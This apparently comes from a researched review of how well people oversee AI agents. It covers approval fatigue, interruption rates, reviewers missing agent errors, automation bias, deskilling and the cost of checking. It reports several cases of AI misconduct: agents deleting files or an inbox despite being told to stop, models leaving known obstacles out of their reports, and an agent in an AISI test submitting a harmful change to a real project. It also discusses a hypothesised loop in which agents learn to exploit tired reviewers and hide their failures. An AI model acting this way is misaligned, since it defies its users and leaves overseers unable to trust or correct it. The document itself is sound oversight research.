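Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent prompts with little useful information push people towards approving everything. Rigid protections can also lead people to turn them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

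The study cannot show how often people stop dangerous commands, because they rarely report the ones they refused. It also does not show that users were the main cause of the damage. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software to 218, and many reports involved more than one cause. The study does suggest that people often recognise damage once they can see it. In the reports that showed when the user found out, 83% of users noticed at once. That was often too late to undo the damage, as 40% of cases with a known outcome involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

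### Interrupting instead of approving

Some users who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent in other ways. The main evidence is Anthropic's usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which experienced users relied more on automatic approval than less experienced users but also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic interprets this pattern of use as a sign of active monitoring, and concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

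The study's notes offer other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however the agent is supervised. Newcomers also start with a product that asks for approval by default, so some may not have changed the setting yet. Newcomers who can refuse an action at the prompt have less need to interrupt, so more interruptions by experienced users need not mean they stop more actions in total. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, stressed how little intervention changes with experience. The interruption rate nearly doubles, but experienced users still don't interrupt 91% of turns.

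Why users interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing harm was not among the listed reasons, although the list is incomplete and some corrections may have prevented harm.

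Developers also say they interrupt agents mainly to steer the work, though they cite safety more often. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules requiring human approval for every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from fewer such rules. The experiments and surveys give its argument some support, but they do not show that watching an agent works better than approving each of its actions.

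People who watch an agent work also have very little time to intervene. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a deletion can take less than a second. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

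## Can a person find the errors in an agent's finished work?

People find some of the errors in an agent's finished work but miss many others, even when they can see the full trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment at Microsoft Research in which reviewers accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers they saw from a web-using agent. A redesigned display did not change that number. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors when they can test the work directly, or when one bad sign is enough to reject it.

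### What a reviewer has to go on

One of the Microsoft tasks asked how much a family that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The agent gives a dollar amount, a summary of how it reached that amount, and a trace of the pages it opened and the steps it took. The reviewer can check the prices against the aquarium's own price list and the arithmetic with a calculator. A programmer reviewing an agent's code has similar evidence, but usually tests the code with a program that runs it and compares the results with the expected ones.

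Evidence is more useful the less the agent had to do with producing it. The aquarium's price list stays the same if the agent misreads it, whereas the agent's summary will probably repeat the mistake. Tests written by the agent have the same weakness, because an agent that misunderstood the task may test for the wrong thing. Passi and Singh warn against relying on an agent's explanation of why it acted, since a coherent explanation can still be incomplete or false. In a trace, the records of which commands ran and which pages loaded are fairly dependable because the software around the model produces them, but the running commentary is the agent's own account.

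Traces are also long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. A sensible reviewer would skip the log and check the answer by looking up the birthplaces, but that means doing the task again, which the user wanted to avoid.

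### When checking is easier than doing

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A mathematical proof can take years to find, but if its author writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. The reviewer still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, which usually takes far less work than proving it.

An agent's edit is easy to check when the user can undo it. If an agent reformats a document, the user can try the new version and restore the old one if it is worse. Being able to undo the edit doesn't reveal errors, but it makes the work easy to test and limits the harm from any errors the user misses.

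Omissions are much harder to check. In another Microsoft task, the agent had to find all the appetisers with tuna on a recipe site. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a listed recipe contains tuna, but to confirm that the list is complete, they have to search the site as thoroughly as the agent should have. One participant in a later study said they trusted the agent to search completely because "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

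Long reports make both problems worse. A reviewer may need only a minute to check one factual claim, but at that rate checking 200 claims would take more than three hours and still not reveal what the agent left out.

When an agent makes a judgement call, there may be no fact to check it against. The aquarium's price list showed different prices for different days, but not which one to use. The three participants who noticed this wanted to handle it in different ways, such as using the average, the highest or the weekend price.

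### Three studies of a web-using agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, the person and the agent together failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to list the tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to calculate the aquarium savings. Only one of the ten recipe lists was strictly correct, but the researchers did not count reasonable alternatives, or a flaw that one participant had noticed and accepted, as failures.

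The failures were small and easy to overlook. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" design gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that the family did not want guest passes. Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the citations and 15 with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per answer with the specification and six and a half with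 each of the others. Each design came with different questions, so the specification may have had easier ones.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new interface that built the specification into the trace, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new interface, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

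| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. They treat effects of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The new interface helped people find errors moderately faster (*g* = −0.65) but barely changed their overall accuracy (0.18). It also greatly raised their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (0.85).

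With so few participants, all three estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from −1.54 to 0.12 for time, from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy and from 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence. The interface may have saved no time, and it could have made accuracy noticeably better or worse. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and that estimate is based on 11 wrong acceptances with each display.

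The confidence result, if it is real, is the most worrying of the three. With the original display, people felt much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they felt about equally sure in both cases. Telling staff to look again whenever they felt unsure would therefore have caught fewer errors with the new interface.

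The participants' approval carried some information. They accepted nearly all of the right answers, and although half of the answers were wrong before review, about a third of the approved ones were. If the same rates held for an agent that is wrong one time in ten, about one in 20 approved answers would be wrong. That would be an improvement, but not enough to rely on where a single error would be serious.

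Everyday review could be worse than this, because participants had about five minutes per answer and free use of a browser, and many did the task themselves, which several said they would not do in ordinary life. It could also be better, because participants were judging other people's questions, and the researchers had preferred questions that nobody could verify from a single screenshot. The agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken.

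### Why a reasonable-looking process persuades people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". Another thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

An agent can make a sound plan and then misread a page while carrying it out. Checking the plan is therefore less reliable than it is with a colleague, who will usually get the right answer if they go to the right website and compare the right prices. A summary of the plan looks the same whether or not the agent misread a page, which may explain why participants caught the fewest errors with the flowchart.

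Supporting evidence can mislead people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the information they would have relied on. In the third study, people often checked the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the new interface's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The interface put a tick beside each requirement that the agent recorded as met, even if the agent was wrong. The ticks looked like the results of an inspection, although nobody had inspected the work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, may also have contributed.

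People also use the agent's process to find errors, so hiding it would not solve the problem. One participant correctly rejected an answer after seeing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewer had a child, as the question required. Participants also struggled to understand the specification when it was separate from the agent's steps.

### Right answers and wrong methods

In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, reviewers had to examine the agent's process because the output alone was misleading. The researchers test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies near a small light to compare how fast they moved with the light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group.

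The researchers at first counted the task as a success because the agent produced a tidy file and its figures fell within the test's margin of error. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with another set of flies, and it hides how much the flies differ. A reviewer who only compared the output with the known answer would have approved a method that worked by luck. Real research usually has no known answer to compare with.

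The laboratory's other example is an error that a person can miss even after looking at both the output and the general process. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. This can involve moving data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible.

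The lead researcher had a quick check for larger mistakes. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. But a shift of one frame in the labels would leave those lines unchanged. A reviewer could find the shift by comparing a few labels with the original video, which is quick for someone who already suspects this kind of error. Expertise helps here mainly because an expert knows where to look.

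### When the idea of "correct" changes

The fruit-fly task at least had an accepted method, whereas users of general-purpose agents often decide what they want while the work is under way. In the first Microsoft study, some participants added items to an order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they had the result. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided five was "probably good enough".

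That participant noticed the error and let it pass, so a low catch rate can partly reflect people's willingness to accept imperfect work. This is reasonable for a person planning dinner, but riskier when somebody else relies on the approval. A colleague who receives an approved list of "all" the recipes cannot know that the reviewer saw a gap and accepted it.

Shifting standards also make review hard to measure. The third study avoided this problem by using questions with one accepted answer, so it tested a simpler task than many reviewers face. Even those answers can depend on unstated assumptions. The official answer to one question about shipping prices was for a parcel not going to a home address, since home delivery would have required the agent to tick an extra box. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to remain important as models improve, partly because users' standards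 shift.

### What agents leave out of their reports

A reviewer can question an assumption only if there is some sign of it. When OpenAI released two new models in November 2026, it found that in two tests they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card (OpenAI's safety report on the models) calls these "known obstacles". The models had therefore met the obstacles and left them out of their reports.

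Suppose an agent has to add up a company's sales for the year, but the file for March is missing. It adds the other 11 months and reports the result as the annual total. The arithmetic is right, every file it cites exists, and the total looks plausible, so the reviewer would have to count the files to find the error. If the agent had said that the March file was missing, the error would have been obvious.

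The failed attempt to open the file may still appear in the trace, so there is good reason to search a trace for failed steps before reading it for general plausibility. A display can also help by showing what the agent was unable to find. One participant in the second Microsoft study preferred the specification for this reason, and felt that the other designs suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any".

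Despite these omissions, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. But a reviewer who relies on the agent's report could still miss more problems in a newer model's work than in an older model's, even if the newer model's work is better.

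### A harmful contribution that people stopped

Human review succeeded in a more serious case in July 2026, described in *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an agent went beyond its task and submitted a harmful change to a real open-source project. A human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, rejected it. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm.

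A member of the public who suspected the code helped by opening it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. An outside student warned the project, according to a Reuters report published by Carrier Management (2026). He began to doubt himself after pushback, but held firm after Anthropic's Claude chatbot confirmed his suspicions.

The circumstances favoured the reviewers. The change was an unmerged pull request, so they had time to investigate. They also had a narrower question to answer than the aquarium users did, because one harmful element was enough to reject the change. Nobody on the project had asked the agent for this work, so the reviewers also had less reason to want it finished.

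A single success cannot show how often reviewers catch harmful contributions, because the ones they accept may never be discovered. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow", because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The test conditions were also unusual, as AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters.

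AISI's staff did not notice the behaviour as it happened, between 25 and 28 July. They began to investigate only when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Once they knew something was wrong, they found the harmful change quickly. They then reviewed the records of all 122 test runs, using automated scans and expert reading, and found that agents had acted outside the test's limits in ten of them.

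## Why do capable reviewers miss errors?

Capable reviewers miss errors largely because people are bad at checking a mostly reliable system, however skilled they are. AISI's staff, for example, found the harmful change only once they had a reason to look. Psychologists have described several ways attention and judgement fail in this kind of work. Relying on AI may also gradually weaken the skills a reviewer needs.

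### How attention fades

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring. After a user has approved 40 harmless prompts, the next one looks like all the others, and clicking "approve" becomes automatic. Mitchell and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People use fast thinking for routine decisions and do not easily switch to slow thinking mid-task. Anthropic's testers had a lower catch rate after 50 or more prompts, which fits this account.

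Requiring people to respond does not ensure that they think. A classic way to keep plant operators alert was to have them log instrument readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, also fails quickly. Bainbridge cites experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for at most about half an hour. She concluded that no human can reliably watch for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, though this leaves open who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

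Better agents make the vigilance problem worse. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer sees 50 actions a day, she will see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days. On the other days, careful reading will turn up nothing.

### How a suggestion sways the reviewer

Automation bias can mislead even an attentive reviewer who has seen the machine's answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

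| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. Still, expertise gave only partial protection. The most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

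Anchoring is a related bias in which people's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. It can happen as easily with a colleague's guess as with a machine's. If anchoring is the main problem, reviewers should do better when they form their own view before seeing the machine's. The order should matter less if they mainly defer to the machine because they think it knows better.

### Forty-eight doctors and a failing AI

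*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) tested this directly in a trial with 48 physicians. The physicians listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had set its advice to get worse during the trial. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

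The physicians' accuracy fell with the AI's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake matched its advice. Some of those mistakes would have happened anyway, because the recordings were hard. But half of the physicians also classified each recording before seeing the advice, and these first answers did not become significantly less accurate. In the last three blocks, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than unaided physicians.

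Few of them realised that the AI was becoming less reliable. When the experiment ended, 6 of the 48 mentioned this without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although by the end it was getting everything wrong.

Physicians did no better when they formed a view before seeing the AI's advice. In the last block, those who answered on their own first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better for those who answered first. The result is still hard to explain by anchoring alone, because these physicians had their own answer before they saw the AI's and often gave it up.

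Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. As the AI got worse, those who answered before seeing its advice became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers did not get worse. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The physicians had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken a disagreement as their own mistake.

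The trial has several weaknesses as a model of real work. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that the system was broken, so it is hard to tell what caused the results there. Few real systems fail so completely within 40 cases, but a slower or subtler fault would probably be harder to notice. These physicians could also replay the original evidence as often as they liked, which many reviewers of agents cannot do.

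### Losing track of the work

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on in a system and understanding what it means. People who control a process by hand build this knowledge as they work, while those who only supervise have to reconstruct it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They needed a set of predictions and half-made decisions, which they could not get from a glance at the dials. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system must act without those predictions and decisions.

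A user who returns to an agent after 40 minutes and finds a permission prompt is in a similar position. The prompt shows one command, but whether the command is sensible may depend on a dozen choices the agent has already made. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", though this is only one person's account.

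Automation can also hide a growing fault. Bainbridge observed that an automatic controller may keep compensating for a problem, so the readings look normal until the controller can no longer compensate. An agent that works around a failing tool without reporting it could have the same effect. The user would see steady progress and then a breakdown whose cause lay much earlier in the run.

### The irony of automation

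The best-known name for these problems, the "ironies of automation," comes from Bainbridge's 1983 paper. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the human operator, including rare emergencies. The more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the operator, who gets less practice at the job.

She starts by comparing how skilled and unskilled operators move a plant to a new output level. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. These skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a novice. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

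She also warned that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Software teams may face the same problem. Many people who now review agents' code learned to find bugs by writing programs themselves, and their successors may not get that practice.

A company may install an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge thought the operator could judge only whether the decisions seemed broadly acceptable, and called it impossible to check them properly. Reviewers of AI agents can sometimes avoid this problem, because some results are much easier to check than to produce, but not when they have to judge each decision on its merits.

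### Does using AI weaken skills?

Bainbridge reasoned from industrial experience. Newer studies have measured whether people who use AI lose skills or fail to learn new ones, and the evidence is stronger that they fail to learn new ones.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned half to work with a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and then took a quiz on the library without AI.

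Shen and Tamkin report that the group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent as long as 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. The score gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a code reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the participants without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. An earlier pilot with 20 people also found lower quiz scores with AI, but in that pilot the AI did save time.

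Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny. The participants also chose how to work, so the second group may simply have been keener to learn.

The experiment measured one hour of learning, so it does not show that experienced programmers forget what they know. It also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which do not require users to think through a series of questions. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, but the result does not favour the company's products.

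The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

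Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 procedures, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how many adenomas they found.

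The results with AI are another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, using it should have brought the rate back to at least its old level, unless the AI helped them little. A change in the patients or the workload would explain both falls.

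A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after giving it up, a difference that was not significant. Three got worse and three got better. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI, but their results after giving it up were about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

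This trial does not refute the Polish study, because it used a cruder measure and was too small to rule out a modest decline. Its doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive on days without AI, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Even a temporary loss would matter for people who review agents, since most of them use AI every day.

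### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues propose that weak review could also make the agents themselves harder to review, extending their argument that training on tired users' ratings rewards whatever wins approval. Developers also judge agents partly by how often users reject the agents' actions. A tired reviewer accepts a plan because it reads well, even when an alert one might have questioned it and withheld approval. If the developer counts that approval as a success, the next model's plans may be easier to skim. Reviewers then scrutinise them less, and their approvals become an even worse guide to quality.

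This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want well-checked, correct work. Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, where a system learns to score well on a measure without achieving the measure's purpose. Here, the system would learn to exploit the reviewer's fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its reviewer won't inspect could hide its failures.

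The loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". There is evidence for parts of it, namely that reviewers become less careful and that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers. But Mitchell and colleagues cite no case in which approvals from tired users made a later agent harder to oversee. Developers could also weaken the loop by ignoring hasty approvals or relying less on human ratings. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are already moving towards feedback from other AI models, and see this as a further problem because it gives people less chance to correct a model. This shift would also make approvals from tired users matter less in training.

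### Do people adapt?

One objection is that these effects are modest and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete. On this view, it would be a mistake to design permanent safeguards around beginners' habits.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are a different kind of tool. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action partway through a plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Their evidence that the harm is already happening is weaker, consisting mainly of users' own reports of failing attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows how many errors reviewers miss.

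Older experiments offer some support for the objection. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its main finding was that, on average, people working with AI did no better than whichever of the two did better alone, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same research. These experiments predate today's agents, so they are useful mainly as history.

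Comparing a human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test. If a doctor alone is right 70% of the time, an AI alone 90% and the two together 85%, the pair fails, even though the doctor has improved by 15 points. But it is the right test for deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that already works well, because in this example the reviewer has made the system worse. The same thing happened in the first block of the heart-sound trial, where the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who used it 81%.

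The reanalysis found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Human-AI combinations did somewhat better when participants found out whether their decisions had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. This evidence is tentative because it comes from comparing different studies, and no experiment varied the feedback directly. But it suggests that people can learn when to trust an AI if they see how its advice turns out.

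Reviewers are therefore more likely to adapt to some of these problems than to others. Feedback might teach them to resist a wrong suggestion, but Mackworth's volunteers lost concentration because almost nothing happened, and more of the same experience is unlikely to help. Reviewers of agents may also get little useful feedback. A user who approves a command that deletes the wrong files may find out within seconds, but one who accepts a plausible wrong figure in a report may never find out, and will trust the next report a little more.

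## What does checking cost, and who pays?

Careful checking uses up much of the time that people hope to save by giving work to an agent. In an OpenAI study of office tasks, expert review took about 27% as long as doing the work, and redoing rejected work used up most of the remaining saving. A user can save time by checking less, but somebody else may then have to deal with the errors. Reviewers therefore have a practical reason to check less carefully, as well as limited attention and judgement.

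### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task would take *H* hours to do by hand. A user gives it to an agent instead and spends *R* hours reviewing the result. The result is right with probability *p*. If it is wrong, the review catches the problem with probability *d*, and the user then redoes the whole task. The user's expected time is

*R* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *H*

and the share of tasks that end with an undetected error is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*).

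Suppose a task takes four hours by hand and one hour to review. The agent is right 70% of the time, and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong results and redoes those tasks by hand. The expected time is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.96 hours, about half the time needed by hand, and 6% of tasks end with an undetected error.

Delegation saves time as long as

*R* / *H* < 1 − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here the right-hand side is 0.76, so the review could take just over three hours before the user would be better off working alone. If the agent were right only 30% of the time, the limit would be about an hour and three quarters.

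Awkwardly, the formula implies that a better catch rate makes the user slower. Someone who spent the hour reviewing and caught nothing would finish in one hour instead of 1.96, because they would never redo anything.

### Why skipping review is tempting

The table below keeps the same task and agent but varies the review. The catch rates are illustrative. The last column adds 20 hours of somebody's time for each error the review misses.

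| Review | Catch rate | User's time | Tasks with an undetected error | Total time, including missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 hours | 30% | 6.00 hours |
| 15-minute skim | 30% | 0.61 hours | 21% | 4.81 hours |
| One hour | 80% | 1.96 hours | 6% | 3.16 hours |
| Two hours | 95% | 3.14 hours | 1.5% | 3.44 hours |

Skipping review is the best choice if only the user's time counts, but the worst once missed errors count too. It then takes longer than doing the task by hand, which takes four hours. The two-hour review is also slightly wasteful, because the extra errors it catches would have taken less time to deal with than the extra review does.

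The right amount of checking therefore depends on what a missed error costs. In this example, a one-hour review is better than none only if a missed error costs more than about eight hours. Above about 57 hours, even the two-hour review is not enough, and the user would be better off doing the task by hand, assuming they would make no mistakes. The independent researcher Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this second kind of threshold the "break-even defect cost". He wants studies to report it whenever a tool saves time but lets more errors through, so that readers can compare it with what a missed error would cost them.

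Users also have to guess how reliable the agent is, and a wrong guess can waste a lot of time. Lijo tested this with an AI model that reviewed short financial briefs, each containing nine figures. He told the reviewer to count 3 minutes for each figure it looked up and 10 hours for each error it missed. In one part of the test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Counted this way, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The experiment does not show that people would respond in the same way, but they face the same trade-off.

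### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out false alarms and the time it takes to write instructions and wait for the agent. If the reviewer in the example rejected one in ten correct results, needless rework would add about 17 minutes to the average task.

Other simplifications make delegation look worse than it is. A user who finds a wrong date in a report can correct it in a minute, without redoing four hours of work. The formula also leaves out the mistakes people make when they work by hand and the time spent reviewing their work. In many offices, a manager would read the report whoever wrote it, so only the extra reading time counts against using the agent.

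Finally, the formula uses a fixed catch rate, although the actual rate depends on review time, the reviewer's fatigue and how often errors occur. A company that halved the review time in its budget but assumed the same catch rate would overestimate its savings.

### OpenAI's estimate for office work

The most detailed measurement of review time comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and film editors. On the 220 tasks analysed for cost, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the task and 109 minutes to review a model's work. In wages, that is $361 to do the task and $86 to review it.

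GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated how long a task would take an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. Their calculation matches the formula above with a perfect catch rate and a few minutes added for the model to run. Other experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human version 39% of the time. The average task would therefore take about 4.5 minutes for the model to run, 109 for review and 0.61 × 404 for redoing work, or 360 minutes in total. That is 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. Letting the expert ask for new attempts until one was good enough would raise the speed-up to 1.39 times. The older GPT-4o ran faster than GPT-5, but experts rarely preferred its work, and using it would have taken them longer than working alone.

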